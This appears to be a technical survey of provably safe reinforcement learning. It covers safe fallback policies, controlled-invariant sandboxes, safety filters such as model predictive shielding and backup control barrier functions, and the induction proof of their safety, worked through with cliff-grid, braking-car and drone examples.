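# Provable safety for a policy that starts from a safe fallback and learns inside a known safe sandbox

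## The question and the terms it needs

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error, adjusting its behaviour to increase the total of a numerical reward. Safe reinforcement learning also requires that certain outcomes never happen, or happen only rarely, whatever reward they bring. Engineers often start with a crude controller that they already trust to keep the machine safe, such as a drone's hover routine or a chemical plant's shutdown procedure, and a range of conditions in which they know it can do so. The question is what it takes to prove that a learner that starts from such a controller and stays within such a range is safe, both during and after learning, and how much reward it loses by staying within that range.

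### A grid with a cliff

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule P(s′ | s, a) that gives the probability of moving to state s′ after action a in state s, a reward for each step, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means the next state depends only on the present state and action.

The Farama Foundation's *Cliff Walking*, a practice environment for learning programs, is a very small example. A player crosses a grid of 4 rows and 12 columns from the bottom-left corner to the bottom-right corner, moving up, down, left or right. The ten cells between those corners are a cliff. Each step earns a reward of −1, except that a step into the cliff earns −100 and returns the player to the start. In the default version, every move succeeds. In a slippery version, the player sometimes moves at right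 angles to the intended direction.

A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state, possibly at random. Its return is the sum of rewards over time with later ones discounted, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third as much as an immediate one. The learner looks for the policy with the highest expected return. Without discounting, the best route across the grid runs along the cliff edge (one step up, eleven right, one down) and has a return of −13, compared with −17 for the route along the top row.

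The failure set is the set of states that the system must never enter. In the grid as Farama Foundation specifies it, a fall only reduces the reward. If the ten cliff cells are treated as a failure set, no saving in steps can make up for a fall. A fallback policy is one known in advance to keep the system out of the failure set when it starts from any of a given set of states, usually while earning less reward. "Always move up" is an example. In the default version of the grid, it never falls from any cell off the cliff, but it also never reaches the goal, so it loses a point at every step forever. The task policy is the one being trained to earn reward.

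### Why learners fall

Suppose the learner does not know where the cliff is. A common method, Q-learning, keeps a table that estimates the return for each pair of state and action, and it corrects an entry only when the learner takes that action in that state. Let all entries start at zero. The learner loses at least one point with every action, so the entry for an action it tries drops below zero, and the untried actions then look best. In a cell just above the cliff, "down" is one of these untried actions, and its entry stays at zero until the learner takes it and falls. Eleven pairs lead over the edge (down from ten cells, right from the start), and a fall at one of them does not change the other ten entries. The theorem that Q-learning finds the best policy requires the learner to keep trying every pair, including these eleven.

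A learner that generalises from one cell to its neighbours needs fewer falls, but without outside information it still needs some. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) write in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* that an ordinary agent explores at random and carries out undesired actions several times to learn. The standard rules for exploration, meaning the choice of actions for what they might teach, do not prevent this. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) note in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* that the epsilon-greedy rule takes a random action some fixed fraction of the time, and the R-max rule treats whatever the learner has not tried as promising. They suspected that cleverer exploration could do more harm, because a bad plan followed consistently may be more insidious than random moves.

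An agent learning to play a video game can do only limited damage, but one learning to fly a real helicopter can crash it. Even a little prior knowledge helps a lot. The paper's example is a person who wants to learn about tigers and has to choose between buying a tiger and buying a book about them.

### Two proposals and a dive

Engineers commonly supply that knowledge by hand. They program the helicopter to override its learned policy and climb whenever it gets too close to the ground. Amodei and colleagues thought this worked well when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them, but doubted it would work for, say, an agent running a power grid. They also listed more principled approaches, two of which matter here.

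In "bounded exploration", the designers know that part of the state space is safe, meaning that even the worst action there is recoverable or does limited harm. They let the learner explore freely inside it. For example, a quadcopter can explore freely far from the ground because a human or another policy has time to rescue it if something goes wrong. "Trusted policy oversight" requires a trusted policy and a model of the environment, and restricts exploration to actions from which that policy can recover. The quadcopter may dive towards the ground as long as the trusted policy can pull it out of the dive in time.

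For example, suppose a drone is 60 metres up and falling at 20 metres per second. The trusted policy can brake at 10 metres per second squared, so stopping from speed v takes v²/20 metres. The learner proposes to dive for another second, gaining 5 metres per second. The drone would then be at 37.5 metres, falling at 25 metres per second, and would need 31.25 metres to stop, so the action passes the check. The learner then proposes the same action again. This would leave the drone at 10 metres, falling at 30 metres per second and needing 45 metres to stop, so the action fails the check. The trusted policy takes over instead, and the drone stops 6.25 metres above the ground.

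Whether the drone is safe depends on both its height and its speed. At 37.5 metres, it can recover from a speed of 25 metres per second but not 30, so the safe region is a set of pairs of height and speed. The region also depends on how good the trusted policy is and on whether the model is right. If the brakes deliver 8 metres per second squared instead of 10, stopping from 25 metres per second takes 39 metres and the drone crashes, even though the check worked as designed.

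A safety filter applies a check of this kind and replaces the actions that fail it. The task policy and the filter together form the executed policy, which acts on the world. Terms vary between papers. *RECREG* (2026) pairs a task policy with a "backup policy" and calls the filter a shield. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also uses the term "backup policy", and defines the failure set as everything outside the safe set. *RECREG* trains its backup policy alongside the task policy, so its shield relies on a current estimate of where the system is safe, which is a weaker starting point than a fallback policy already known to be safe.

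### Three things called a sandbox

A "sandbox" can mean a set of failure-free states in the real system, like the safe pairs of height and speed. Some known policy must be able to keep the system inside the set forever from any state in it, a property that control theorists call invariance. The learner's actions affect the real machine.

The sandbox can also be a region of policies close to the fallback. Amodei and colleagues suggested using demonstrations to build a baseline policy and then limiting how far exploration may stray from it. Closeness alone doesn't guarantee safety. If a policy moving along a cliff edge copies a safe policy with 99% probability at each step and otherwise walks off, it has about a 63% chance of falling within 100 steps. The region therefore needs a certificate. *SAFEADAPT* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) computes one for neural networks. It starts from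 a network that picks a safe action in every state where an unsafe action exists, computes a box around that network's weights within which every network does the same, and clips the weights back into the box after each training update. The system operates without a filter. The certificate covers the original task and assumes that the network always takes its highest-rated action.

"Sandbox" can also mean a simulator or an isolated test environment, where a failure does no harm. DeepMind (2019) described a variant in which a program synthesises hypothetical behaviour and a user gives feedback on it, so the agent can learn which states are unsafe without visiting them. Amodei and colleagues expected that some real-world exploration would probably always be necessary, since no simulator captures a complex situation perfectly.

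Without a qualifier, "sandbox" below means the region of states.

### How strong a guarantee

This literature uses "safe" for guarantees of at least three different strengths. F denotes the failure set, sₜ the state at step t, and T the length of a run.

- Failure never happens: sₜ is outside F at every step, whatever disturbances the model allows.
- Failure has probability at most δ: P(sₜ is in F for some t ≤ T) ≤ δ.
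- Expected cost stays within a budget d: E[Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ d, where c is a cost that the designer attaches to unsafe steps.

Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Learning in Robotics*, rank guarantees in much the same order, but their probability applies to each time step separately, so the chance of failure grows with the length of the run. If the steps are independent, a policy that is safe at each step with probability 0.999 will fail in 63% of runs of a thousand steps.

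The budget is the most popular of the three, largely because it has the same mathematical form as the return. It is easy to overrate because it limits only the average cost. With a budget of 1 per run, a policy that has a cost of 0 in 98 runs out of 100 and 40 in each of the other two meets the budget, since its average cost is 0.8. If each step in the failure set has a cost of 1, a policy that spends one step there in every run also meets the budget.

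A tight enough budget on expected failure steps also limits the probability of failure. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) explain in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* that the probability of at least one failure is no larger than the sum, over the steps, of the probability of being in the failure set at that step. This sum is the expected number of failure steps, so a budget of 0.01 keeps the probability of failure at or below 1%. The converse does not hold, since a policy that fails in 1% of runs but then spends 50 steps in the failure set has an expected count of 0.5. The bound also requires an undiscounted cost. With γ = 0.99, a failure at step 500 counts for less than 0.007, so a policy that is certain to fail at step 500, and then stops, would meet a budget of 0.01. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*,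 likewise note that a suitable cost can imply the probability constraint, although the two formulations are not equivalent.

Some safety guarantees hold with high probability but limit only expected cost. In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) start from a conservative fallback policy and prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, their learner keeps expected cost within a budget in every training episode. The δ covers the chance that the learned model of the environment is badly wrong. It does not bound the chance that a given run goes badly, which can happen even when expected cost is within budget.

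Krasowski and colleagues reserve "provably safe" for methods with hard guarantees in both training and operation. These methods need a model that covers all of the real system's safety-relevant behaviour. A probabilistic guarantee is a better fit where nobody can bound the disturbances and modelling errors. Brunke and colleagues point out that safety guarantees can come only from the assumptions built into the problem. Alignment theory, which studies how to make AI systems do what people intend, uses the same structure on a larger scale. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) defines a guaranteed safe system as one with a quantitative guarantee, which a verifier produces from a model of the world and a specification of what counts as safe. In the drone example, the braking model is the world model, not hitting the ground is the specification, and the stopping-distance check is the verifier.

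### During learning and after it

A guarantee also has to specify whether it covers the learning period or only the final policy. Suppose a Q-learner crosses the cliff grid while taking a random action 10% of the time. It learns the correct route, along the edge, but still falls in roughly one crossing in five because a random step down is fatal on ten cells in a row. When the random actions are switched off, it crosses safely in 13 steps every time.

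Wachi and colleagues sorted the field's algorithms by this distinction. Of the eighteen they listed that learn by interacting with the environment under an expected-cost budget, only one, called DOPE, came with a safety guarantee during training. Learning from a fixed set of recorded data avoids the problem because the learner does not act until training is over. Mestres and colleagues later found that standard methods still generally do not guarantee their constraints throughout learning. Their own method gives an approximate guarantee. If the initial policy is safe, the constraint violation stays below a small margin over K updates with probability at least 1 − Kδ, where δ is the failure chance allowed for each update. Reaching 95% confidence over a thousand updates therefore requires a δ of 1 in 20,000.

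The first question is which conditions on the fallback policy, the sandbox and the filter a designer can prove will keep the executed policy out of the failure set, both during learning and afterwards. This includes how strong the guarantee is and which part of the arrangement the proof depends on. The second question is what the learner loses. Wendl and colleagues tolerate poor reward during learning but not a breach of safety. They measure the poor reward as regret, which is the return lost while learning compared with a reference policy. Their reference is the best policy that respects the constraint.

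In the grid, suppose the designers can guarantee the safety of only the top two rows and the cells at either end that connect them to the start and the goal. The best route inside that sandbox takes 15 steps instead of 13, so the learner loses 2 points on every crossing, or 2,000 over a thousand crossings. It will never learn that the rest of the third row was safe.

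## When a set of states is a safe sandbox

A car is heading for a wall 100 metres from its starting point, and its brakes can slow it by at most 5 metres per second squared. A state is a pair (x, v) of position and speed, and the failure set is every state with x above 100. Stopping from speed v takes v²/10 metres, so the car can avoid the wall only if x + v²/10 ≤ 100.

When the car is at 50 metres and moving at 20 metres per second, it needs 40 metres to stop and comes to rest at 90 metres. At 25 metres per second, it needs 62.5 metres but has only 50 before the wall, so even under full braking it hits the wall 2.8 seconds later at about 11 metres per second. A sandbox defined as "everywhere short of the wall" would include this second state, even though no safety filter could prevent the crash from there.

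*Backup Control Barrier Functions* (Chen, Jankovic and colleagues, 2021) uses the same example with variables in place of numbers. It writes the car's margin as h = C − s − v²/(2u), where C is the position of the wall, s is the position of the car, v is its speed and u is the strongest braking. In the two states above, h is 10 and −12.5. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) calls the two regions the constraint set and the safe set. The constraint set contains the states that would be safe if the controller had no limits, and the safe set contains those that are safe with the machine's actual controller.

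### Staying inside, getting back

A sandbox must be controlled invariant, meaning that some policy can keep the system inside the set forever, whatever disturbances the model allows. The set of all positions short of the wall doesn't qualify, because a car that is still moving when it reaches 100 metres is about to leave. The set x + v²/10 ≤ 100 is controlled invariant because full braking keeps x + v²/10 constant as the car moves forward and slows, so the car never crosses the edge.

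The definition requires only that some policy keeps the system inside the set, and the designer's fallback may not be that policy. In the slippery version of the cliff grid, "always move up" is unsafe from the start corner because a slip to the right lands the player in the cliff. Pushing left against the boundary is safe, because the player either stays put or slides up. The start corner therefore belongs to a controlled-invariant set, but a designer whose only fallback is "always move up" cannot include it in the sandbox.

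The union of two controlled-invariant sets is also controlled-invariant, since in each state the system can follow the policy for the set it is in. So a largest controlled-invariant set without failures exists, called the maximal safe set or the viability kernel. For the car, this set is x + v²/10 ≤ 100, because no policy can exceed the car's maximum braking. A sandbox can be much smaller. For example, the states in which the car is parked short of the wall form a valid sandbox, but a learner confined to them would learn very little about driving.

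Invariance is easily confused with returnability and ergodicity, which are conditions about getting back to a state. A state is returnable if the system can get from it to a chosen home state. An environment is ergodic if the system can get from any state to any other. In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) informally describe ergodicity as the condition that any mistake can eventually be forgiven. They note that almost all exploration methods rely on ergodicity for their guarantees, and that most physical systems don't satisfy it.

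A system can have either property without the other. Suppose a Mars rover can descend slopes of 45 degrees but climb only 5. If it drives down into a steep crater, it can never get back out, even though the crater floor is controlled-invariant and free of failures. In the cliff grid, by contrast, the player can recover from every fall by starting again, but a fall is still a failure if the cliff is the failure set. Invariance is the right condition for keeping a system out of the failure set, but it doesn't stop a learner from losing access to most of the world.

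### When safety depends on the whole policy

Moldovan and Abbeel built their definition of safety on return. An explorer leaves home under an outbound policy, someone recalls it at a random time T, and it switches to a return policy. The explorer doesn't know exactly how its environment works, so it holds a belief, meaning a probability distribution over possible environments. The outbound policy is δ-safe if there is a return policy for which

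E[P(the system reaches home from s_T)] ≥ δ,

where s_T is the state at the recall and the average covers the belief, the recall time and the randomness of the moves. Here δ is the required probability of success, so a higher δ is stricter.

The same return policy has to work in every environment the explorer considers possible. Moldovan and Abbeel illustrate this with two equally likely environments, where the way home from a state B goes through a different neighbour in each. A way home exists in both, but an explorer at B doesn't know which one to take, so going to B is unsafe. A fallback policy has to meet the same standard, since it must work before anyone knows which disturbance is coming.

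They also proved that deciding whether a δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm solves every case in time polynomial in the size of the problem. The proof turns 3SAT, a standard hard problem, into a journey. A 3SAT problem is a list of clauses, each containing three true-or-false conditions, and the task is to find an assignment of truth values that makes at least one condition in every clause true. To get home, the explorer must pass through one condition from each clause, and it can move on from a condition only if that condition is true. It believes all assignments are equally likely, so its chance of getting home is above zero exactly when some assignment satisfies every clause.

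To get around this, Moldovan and Abbeel replaced the uncertain environment with its average and subtracted a penalty wherever a transition was uncertain, which gives a lower bound on the probability of return. Any policy that meets the requirement under this bound also meets the real one, but the method rejects some safe policies. They tested it on a simulated rover crossing a 2 by 1 kilometre area of Mars with the slope limits above. An ordinary explorer soon got stuck in a crater, after reducing its uncertainty about the terrain by 3,214 units. An explorer required to be able to return with probability 0.98 reduced it by 7,680 units, and lowering the requirement to 0.70 raised the figure to 35,975. A later algorithm, SafeMDP, also requires a way back before it counts a new state as safe.

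Moldovan and Abbeel also argued against defining safety by sets of states. In their counterexample, two policies take the same first action and pass through the same state. One then alternates between two actions and is safe at the 0.8 level. The other repeats a third action and is certain to end in a state it cannot leave. The shared action and the shared state are therefore neither safe nor unsafe in themselves. They concluded that safety depends on how often a policy visits a state as well as on which states it visits.

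For a simpler example, suppose a bridge collapses in 1% of crossings and a policy must survive with probability at least 0.9. A policy that crosses ten times survives with probability 0.904 and passes, while one that crosses a hundred times survives with probability 0.37 and fails. Both take the same action in the same place, so a list of safe actions that includes crossing allows the second policy, and a list that omits it rules out the first.

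Because of this, defining the sandbox as a set of states fails whenever each step may carry a little risk and the limit applies to the total. The designers can fix the definition by adding the number of past crossings to the state. The sandbox then includes "at the bridge, nine crossings made" but doesn't allow an eleventh crossing. This enlarges the state space, and a realistic system would have many such risks to count.

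The counterexample does not affect worst-case invariance. Crossing the bridge is forbidden from the first time if a collapse is possible in the model, and otherwise the system may cross any number of times. Let S be a controlled-invariant set, and let A(s) be the actions that keep the system in S under every disturbance in the model. Every state in S has at least one such action. Any rule that always picks from A(s) keeps the system in S, whatever the order of the actions and however often they are repeated, because each permitted step adds no risk. A learner needs this freedom because its policy keeps changing and nobody can predict how often it will visit a given state.

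A guarantee of safety requires a bound on the disturbances. *Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics* (2019) notes that random dynamics generally make such a guarantee impossible. If wind gusts follow a bell curve, for example, a strong enough gust could carry a drone into the ground from any height, so the maximal safe set is empty. The designers then have to either assume a largest gust or accept a probability of failure and judge the policy as a whole.

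### Computing the largest set

Elimination can in principle find the maximal safe set. The procedure starts with every state outside the failure set. Each pass deletes the states from which no action is sure to keep the system within the remaining states, and the procedure stops when a pass deletes nothing. With one-second steps, the third pass deletes the state in which the car is at 50 metres and moving at 25 metres per second, because even full braking takes the car to 72.5 metres at 20 metres per second, then to 90 metres at 15, then past the wall.

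Hamilton–Jacobi reachability does the equivalent for systems that move continuously. It solves a differential equation for a value function, which gives the best safety margin the controller can preserve against the worst disturbance. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2017) explains that the guarantees cover bounded disturbances, but the computation required grows exponentially with the number of state dimensions. Solvers usually store one value per grid point. With 50 points per dimension, the car needs 2,500 values, a six-dimensional system needs about 16 billion (roughly 60 gigabytes at four bytes each), and a ten-dimensional system needs about 10¹⁷. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) puts the practical limit at about six dimensions on standard hardware.

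Neural networks can get past the limit by approximating the value function instead of storing it. Feng, Sahin and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control*, learned accurate value functions on benchmark problems with up to 80 dimensions. But even an accurate approximation can classify an unsafe state as safe. *ConDR* (2026) points out that neural methods recover the exact function only as their error shrinks to zero over the whole domain, and proposes training the network to err towards classifying states as unsafe. A safety proof would have to show that the error is on the cautious side at every state, including those not sampled in training. The overview lists scalable certification of learned filters as future work.

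### Simulating the fallback instead

A filter only needs to check whether the fallback can recover from the state the system is about to enter, as with the diving drone, so it doesn't need a map of the whole safe set. Where there is no simple formula for the stopping distance, the filter can simulate the fallback. The state is safe if the fallback reaches a small set where it is known that the system can rest forever, and doesn't fail on the way. For the car, the fallback is full braking, and the resting set is the states where the car has stopped short of the wall. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that checking for such a trajectory avoids computing the maximal invariant set.

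Let B be the resting set and T the length of the simulation. The certified set C_T contains every state from which the fallback keeps the system from failing for T seconds and brings it to B by the end. Chen and colleagues give a short proof that C_T is controlled-invariant if B is. A system that starts in C_T and follows the fallback for a while is still in C_T, because it has the rest of a safe trajectory ahead of it and can stay in B once it gets there.

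The certified set is usually smaller than the maximal one, for two reasons:

- The simulation may be too short. With T = 3 seconds, the car can be certified only at speeds up to 15 metres per second. The state (50, 20) fails the check although it is safe, because stopping takes four seconds. A larger T never shrinks the set.
- The fallback may be poor. If it brakes at only 2.5 metres per second squared, the highest certified speed at 50 metres falls from 22.4 to 15.8 metres per second, however long the simulation.

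A bad fallback therefore costs freedom, but not safety, as long as the resting set is sound and the model is right.

**Model predictive shielding.** Bastani (2019), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding*, turned this check into a filter. The filter simulates one step of the task policy, then up to N steps of the fallback. If the fallback reaches the resting set within those N steps, the system takes the task policy's action. Otherwise it takes the fallback's. Bastani proves by induction over time steps that the system never fails if it starts in the resting set. The proof assumes that the dynamics are known and deterministic and that the robot knows where the obstacles are, but it places no conditions on the task policy.

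The fallback consists of an equilibrium policy, which holds the robot at rest, and a recovery policy, which tries to bring it to rest. Only the equilibrium policy needs a proof. The recovery policy can be anything, including a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, because the filter simulates its behavior before relying on it. If the simulation runs out of time, the filter can treat the state as unsafe, which may reduce reward but doesn't compromise safety.

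Resting is harder for a system that falls over when left alone. Bastani tested the method on a cart that has to move right while balancing a pole within 0.15 radians of upright. Here the resting set is a region around the balance point, which an optimisation certifies for a simple linear controller. The certificate requires polynomial dynamics, which the cart does not have, so Bastani used a polynomial approximation. This loses the formal guarantee, although Bastani expected the approximation to be accurate enough in practice.

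He trained the policies on runs of 200 steps. At that length, the task policy was safe even without the filter and travelled further than with it. In runs of 1,000 steps, the unfiltered policy's safety probability fell to almost zero, while the filtered policy's stayed at 100%. With the equilibrium policy as the only fallback, the cart was also safe but hardly moved, because it could not leave the region around the balance point.

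**Backup control barrier functions.** Model predictive shielding either accepts an action or replaces it. A control barrier function instead limits how quickly the system may use up its safety margin h. The filter picks the control closest to the proposed one that satisfies

dh/dt + α(h) ≥ 0,

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. Far from the edge the margin may shrink quickly, and at the edge it may not shrink at all.

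The car's margin is h = 100 − x − v²/10, which changes at the rate −v(1 + a/5) under acceleration a. At 50 metres and 20 metres per second, h is 10. With α(h) = h, the condition becomes a ≤ −2.5, so the filter makes the car brake at half strength or harder. Model predictive shielding would let it coast until about 60 metres and then make it brake fully.

The hard part is finding a suitable h for a system with limited controls. Chen and colleagues simulate the fallback and define h as the smallest margin along its trajectory, including the margin by which the trajectory ends inside the resting set. They prove that the filter always has a permitted control, because the fallback's action satisfies the condition. The proof assumes a known model in which the control enters linearly, a fallback that keeps the system in the resting set once it is there, and a suitable α. In practice the filter checks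 the trajectory at a finite number of points and uses a bound on how fast the trajectory can change to cover the gaps. Chen and colleagues also compared the certified sets with those from Hamilton–Jacobi computation and found that, with a good fallback, the certified sets were close to the maximum in many practical problems.

Both filters can interfere with the task policy when they don't need to. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) traces this to judging safety by whether the fallback could take over immediately or almost immediately. Suppose a robot has to travel down a hallway that has a side pocket to hide in, while an obstacle as wide as the hallway repeatedly sweeps through. At some moments on the way to the goal, retreating to the pocket would fail but carrying on would succeed. A third filter, gatekeeper, considers many possible times to switch to the fallback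 and accepts the task policy if any of them leads to safety. In simulation, gatekeeper left the task policy in control for 87.5% of the steps, and the robot reached the goal. The figure was 55.3% for model predictive shielding and 28.8% for the barrier function, and with both the robot kept returning to the pocket and never reached the goal.

Gatekeeper's certificate relies on simulating both the task policy and the fallback. So if training changes the task policy partway through a certified stretch, the system has to finish the stretch with the old version or run a new check.

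### Training the fallback to enlarge the set

The certified set depends on the fallback, so a better fallback can give a larger sandbox. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Rabiee and Safari, 2023) trains a fallback while keeping the system safe throughout. Its method, RLBUS, starts with several hand-designed fallbacks, each with its own small resting set, and adds a neural network as another. A state counts as safe if at least one of the fallbacks can bring the system from that state to rest. An untrained network may certify almost nothing beyond the resting sets, but it cannot remove a state that a hand-designed fallback already covers, so the safety theorem holds however bad the network is. The theorem assumes known dynamics and resting sets that don't overlap.

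If only the network can return the system to safety from a given state, that state is certified only for the current version of the network. A training update could invalidate the certificate, so the timing of updates matters. RLBUS updates the network between episodes.

Rabiee and Safari tested the method on a simulated pendulum with a weak motor and two hand-designed fallbacks, one bringing it to rest upright and the other horizontal. The task rewarded holding the pendulum at an angle of 0.8 radians, which was outside the set certified using either fallback. After 100 episodes, the certified set had grown to include this angle. The learner never broke the limits during training and earned more reward than a learner restricted to the two original fallbacks. A learner with no filter broke the limits repeatedly.

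A pendulum has only two state dimensions, few enough for exact computation. The June 2026 paper *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* extends the idea to ten dimensions. Its method, PS2-RL, trains the fallback first and the task policy second. The designers certify a small resting set around an equilibrium, where a linear controller takes over. Training then gives the fallback a reward of βᴺ if it reaches this set safely in N steps, where β is slightly below 1, and 0 otherwise. The best policy under this reward reaches the set safely whenever it can, as fast as it can, so it certifies more states within a fixed simulation time. The fallback is then fixed, and a barrier-function filter built on it corrects every action of the task policy, both during that policy's training and afterwards.

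The theorem requires a known, deterministic model, a certified resting set and a start inside the certified set. Neither policy has to be well trained. A poorly trained fallback leaves the task policy less room to act, and a poorly trained task policy earns less reward, but the executed policy is safe in both cases.

The first test was a simulated vehicle with three state dimensions that had to follow a winding path but stay in its lane, even where the path left it. A hand-designed fallback could recover from 23% of the tested states, and training raised this to 33%. Recovery may have been impossible from most of the others. In a separate test with a longer simulation, the certified set covered 98.18% of the maximal safe set on the cross-section that the researchers examined. They could measure this because three dimensions are few enough for the exact method. The larger set also reduced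 the vehicle's typical sideways error from 0.97 to 0.53 metres.

The second test was a simulated quadrotor with ten state dimensions, flying a vertical loop under a ceiling that cut off the top of the loop. The trained fallback could recover from 84% of the states relevant to the task, compared with 60% for the hand-designed one. Near the ceiling, the figures were 69.3% and 35.5%. Nobody can compute the maximal safe set in ten dimensions, so it is unclear how many of the remaining states a better fallback could recover from. The position error fell from 1.34 to 0.59 metres. Training took 40 minutes for the fallback, on a single graphics processor, and almost 13 hours for the task policy.

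PS2-RL had no violations in 10,000 test episodes on either task. Model predictive shielding was safe in every quadrotor episode but in only 97.8% of the vehicle episodes, where the worst excursion was 0.67 metres outside the lane. The theorem for that method rules out such violations, so the test must have broken at least one of its assumptions. The researchers mention that the controller acted only at sampled moments.

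### When the model is slightly wrong

PS2-RL has not yet been tested on a real quadrotor, where the model would never be exact. Simulating the fallback certifies a state only for the model used in the simulation. If the car's brakes can deliver anywhere from 4 to 5 metres per second squared, the check has to assume 4, and from (50, 20) the car then stops exactly at the wall. In a more complicated system, the worst case is rarely so obvious, and the check has to cover every trajectory the disturbances could produce.

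Two 2026 papers extend backup control barrier functions in this direction. *Robust Adaptive Backup Control Barrier Functions* handles uncertain model parameters, such as brake strength, and *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions* handles errors in estimating the state. The two kinds of error add up. If the speedometer may also read 1 metre per second too low, a car that seems to be at (50, 20) could be travelling at 21 metres per second and need 55 metres to stop, so the designers have to leave that reading out of the sandbox.

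## The safety proof for a learner under a safety filter

Write S for the sandbox and M(s, a) for the set of next states that the model allows after action a in state s. If the model is deterministic, M(s, a) contains one state. If it includes disturbances such as wind, M(s, a) contains a state for each disturbance. The proof that a filtered learner is safe has six premises:

1. The system starts in S.
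2. S contains no failure state.
3. From every state in S, if the system takes the fallback's action, every next state that the model allows is in S.
4. The filter passes a proposed action a in state s only if all of M(s, a) is in S. Otherwise it applies the fallback's action.
5. The model covers what the real system does, so the real next state is always in M(s, a).
6. The filter always acts in time, and training cannot change it.

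The proof is by induction over time steps. The system is in S at the start (premise 1). Suppose it is in S at step t. The filter decides which action the system takes (premise 6). If it passes the task policy's proposal, every next state in the model is in S (premise 4). If it applies the fallback's action, the same is true (premise 3). The real next state is one of those in the model (premise 5), so the system is in S at step t + 1. It therefore stays in S at every step, and since S contains no failure state (premise 2), it never fails.

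This proof doesn't depend on the task policy, the learning algorithm or the reward. It holds whether the task policy starts as a copy of the fallback, a network with random weights or a policy trained to hit the wall. For a learner that stays within a safe sandbox, starting from the safe fallback therefore adds nothing to the guarantee. The fallback matters because the filter can switch to it at any time. Starting the task policy close to the fallback may still be useful, since the filter then has less to correct early in training.

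### One step of the filter

The car from the previous section faces a wall at 100 metres, can brake at 5 metres per second squared, and has a sandbox defined by x + v²/10 ≤ 100. Suppose it is at 50 metres and moving at 22 metres per second, and the filter acts every 0.1 seconds. The sum x + v²/10 is 98.4, so the car is in the sandbox with 1.6 metres to spare.

The task policy proposes coasting, which would take the car to 52.2 metres at the same speed and raise the sum to 100.6. The filter rejects this and brakes fully instead. The car is then at 52.175 metres, moving at 21.5 metres per second, and the sum is still 98.4. Braking as gentle as about 1.35 metres per second squared would also have passed the check.

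The induction covers only the moments when the filter acts, so in some systems the state could leave the sandbox and return between two checks. The car can't do this because x + v²/10 never decreases while it moves forward. If the sum is at most 100 at the end of a step, it was at most 100 throughout the step.

Now suppose the real brakes deliver only 4 metres per second squared. The filter again applies full braking, but the car slows to 21.6 metres per second instead of 21.5. The sum rises to 98.8 and passes 100 after four steps of full braking. The car hits the wall 3.2 seconds after braking began, at about 9 metres per second. The proof fails at premise 5 because the model does not include braking this weak.

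This premise is a claim about the world, so mathematics alone can't establish it. Designers can make it easier to satisfy by widening the model to cover every braking strength from 4 to 5, which lowers the highest speed allowed at 50 metres from 22.4 to 20 metres per second. Tests can then support the claim that the real brakes stay within that range. If engineers observe three million independent braking steps, about 83 hours at ten steps per second, and braking strength never leaves the range, they can conclude with 95% confidence that it does so in fewer than one step in a million, but only under the test conditions.

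The filter can also compare each prediction with the outcome. If the model predicts a speed of at most 21.5 metres per second after one step and the speedometer reads 21.6, the filter can detect the weak brakes, provided the speedometer is accurate enough. This is too late for a car travelling at 22 metres per second with 50 metres left, because it needs 60.5 metres to stop with weak brakes. On an empty road, the same reading would give the engineers time to correct the model.

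### The start and the list of failures

A filter can't save a car that is already at 50 metres and moving at 25 metres per second. Designers can usually start with the car parked, but the system may also have to start while the car is moving, such as after a computer reboot or when a human driver hands over control. The system should therefore check that it is in the sandbox before it lets the task policy act. For the car, this takes one evaluation of the formula.

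The proof also covers only the failures that the designers listed. If they listed hitting a wall but not hitting a cyclist, a car that can always stop before the wall may still hit a cyclist. The only remedy is to add the missing failures to the failure set.

Some failures are hard to list as states because they depend on history. In the Atari game Seaquest, the player steers a submarine that rescues divers, and one rule that *RECREG* enforces is that the submarine must surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver. Whether a position breaks this rule depends on when the diver came aboard. *RECREG* handles such rules by adding a finite automaton, a simple machine that tracks how close the system is to a breach, and treating each pair of game state and automaton state as a single state. Failure is then an ordinary set of states, so the induction applies. The automaton also enlarges the state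 space. For one rule in a grid world, it had 22 states, which made the combined state space 22 times the size of the original.

### Shields built from formal models

A computer can prove before training begins that the sandbox contains no failures and that the fallback stays inside it, because both are claims about a model. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) credits Alshiekh and colleagues with bringing this approach to reinforcement learning in 2018, under the name "shielding". The designers write the safety rule in a formal language and supply a simplified model of the environment, called a safety abstraction. A program then works out which actions are safe in each state of the abstraction, and the resulting shield blocks the rest.

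In the slippery cliff grid, the abstraction needs only the player's position and the possible moves, not the probability of slipping, because the shield accounts for every possible slip, however unlikely. In the ten cells just above the cliff, moving left or right could end in a slip down, so the shield allows only "up". A learner that knows nothing about the cliff can then explore without falling.

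Classical shields have the same weakness as the car's filter. *RECREG* points out that they need a model built from prior knowledge, usually a pessimistic one, so they suit known environments or simple safety rules. A shield built for the grid without slipping would allow "right" along the cliff edge, so it would fail once the floor became slippery.

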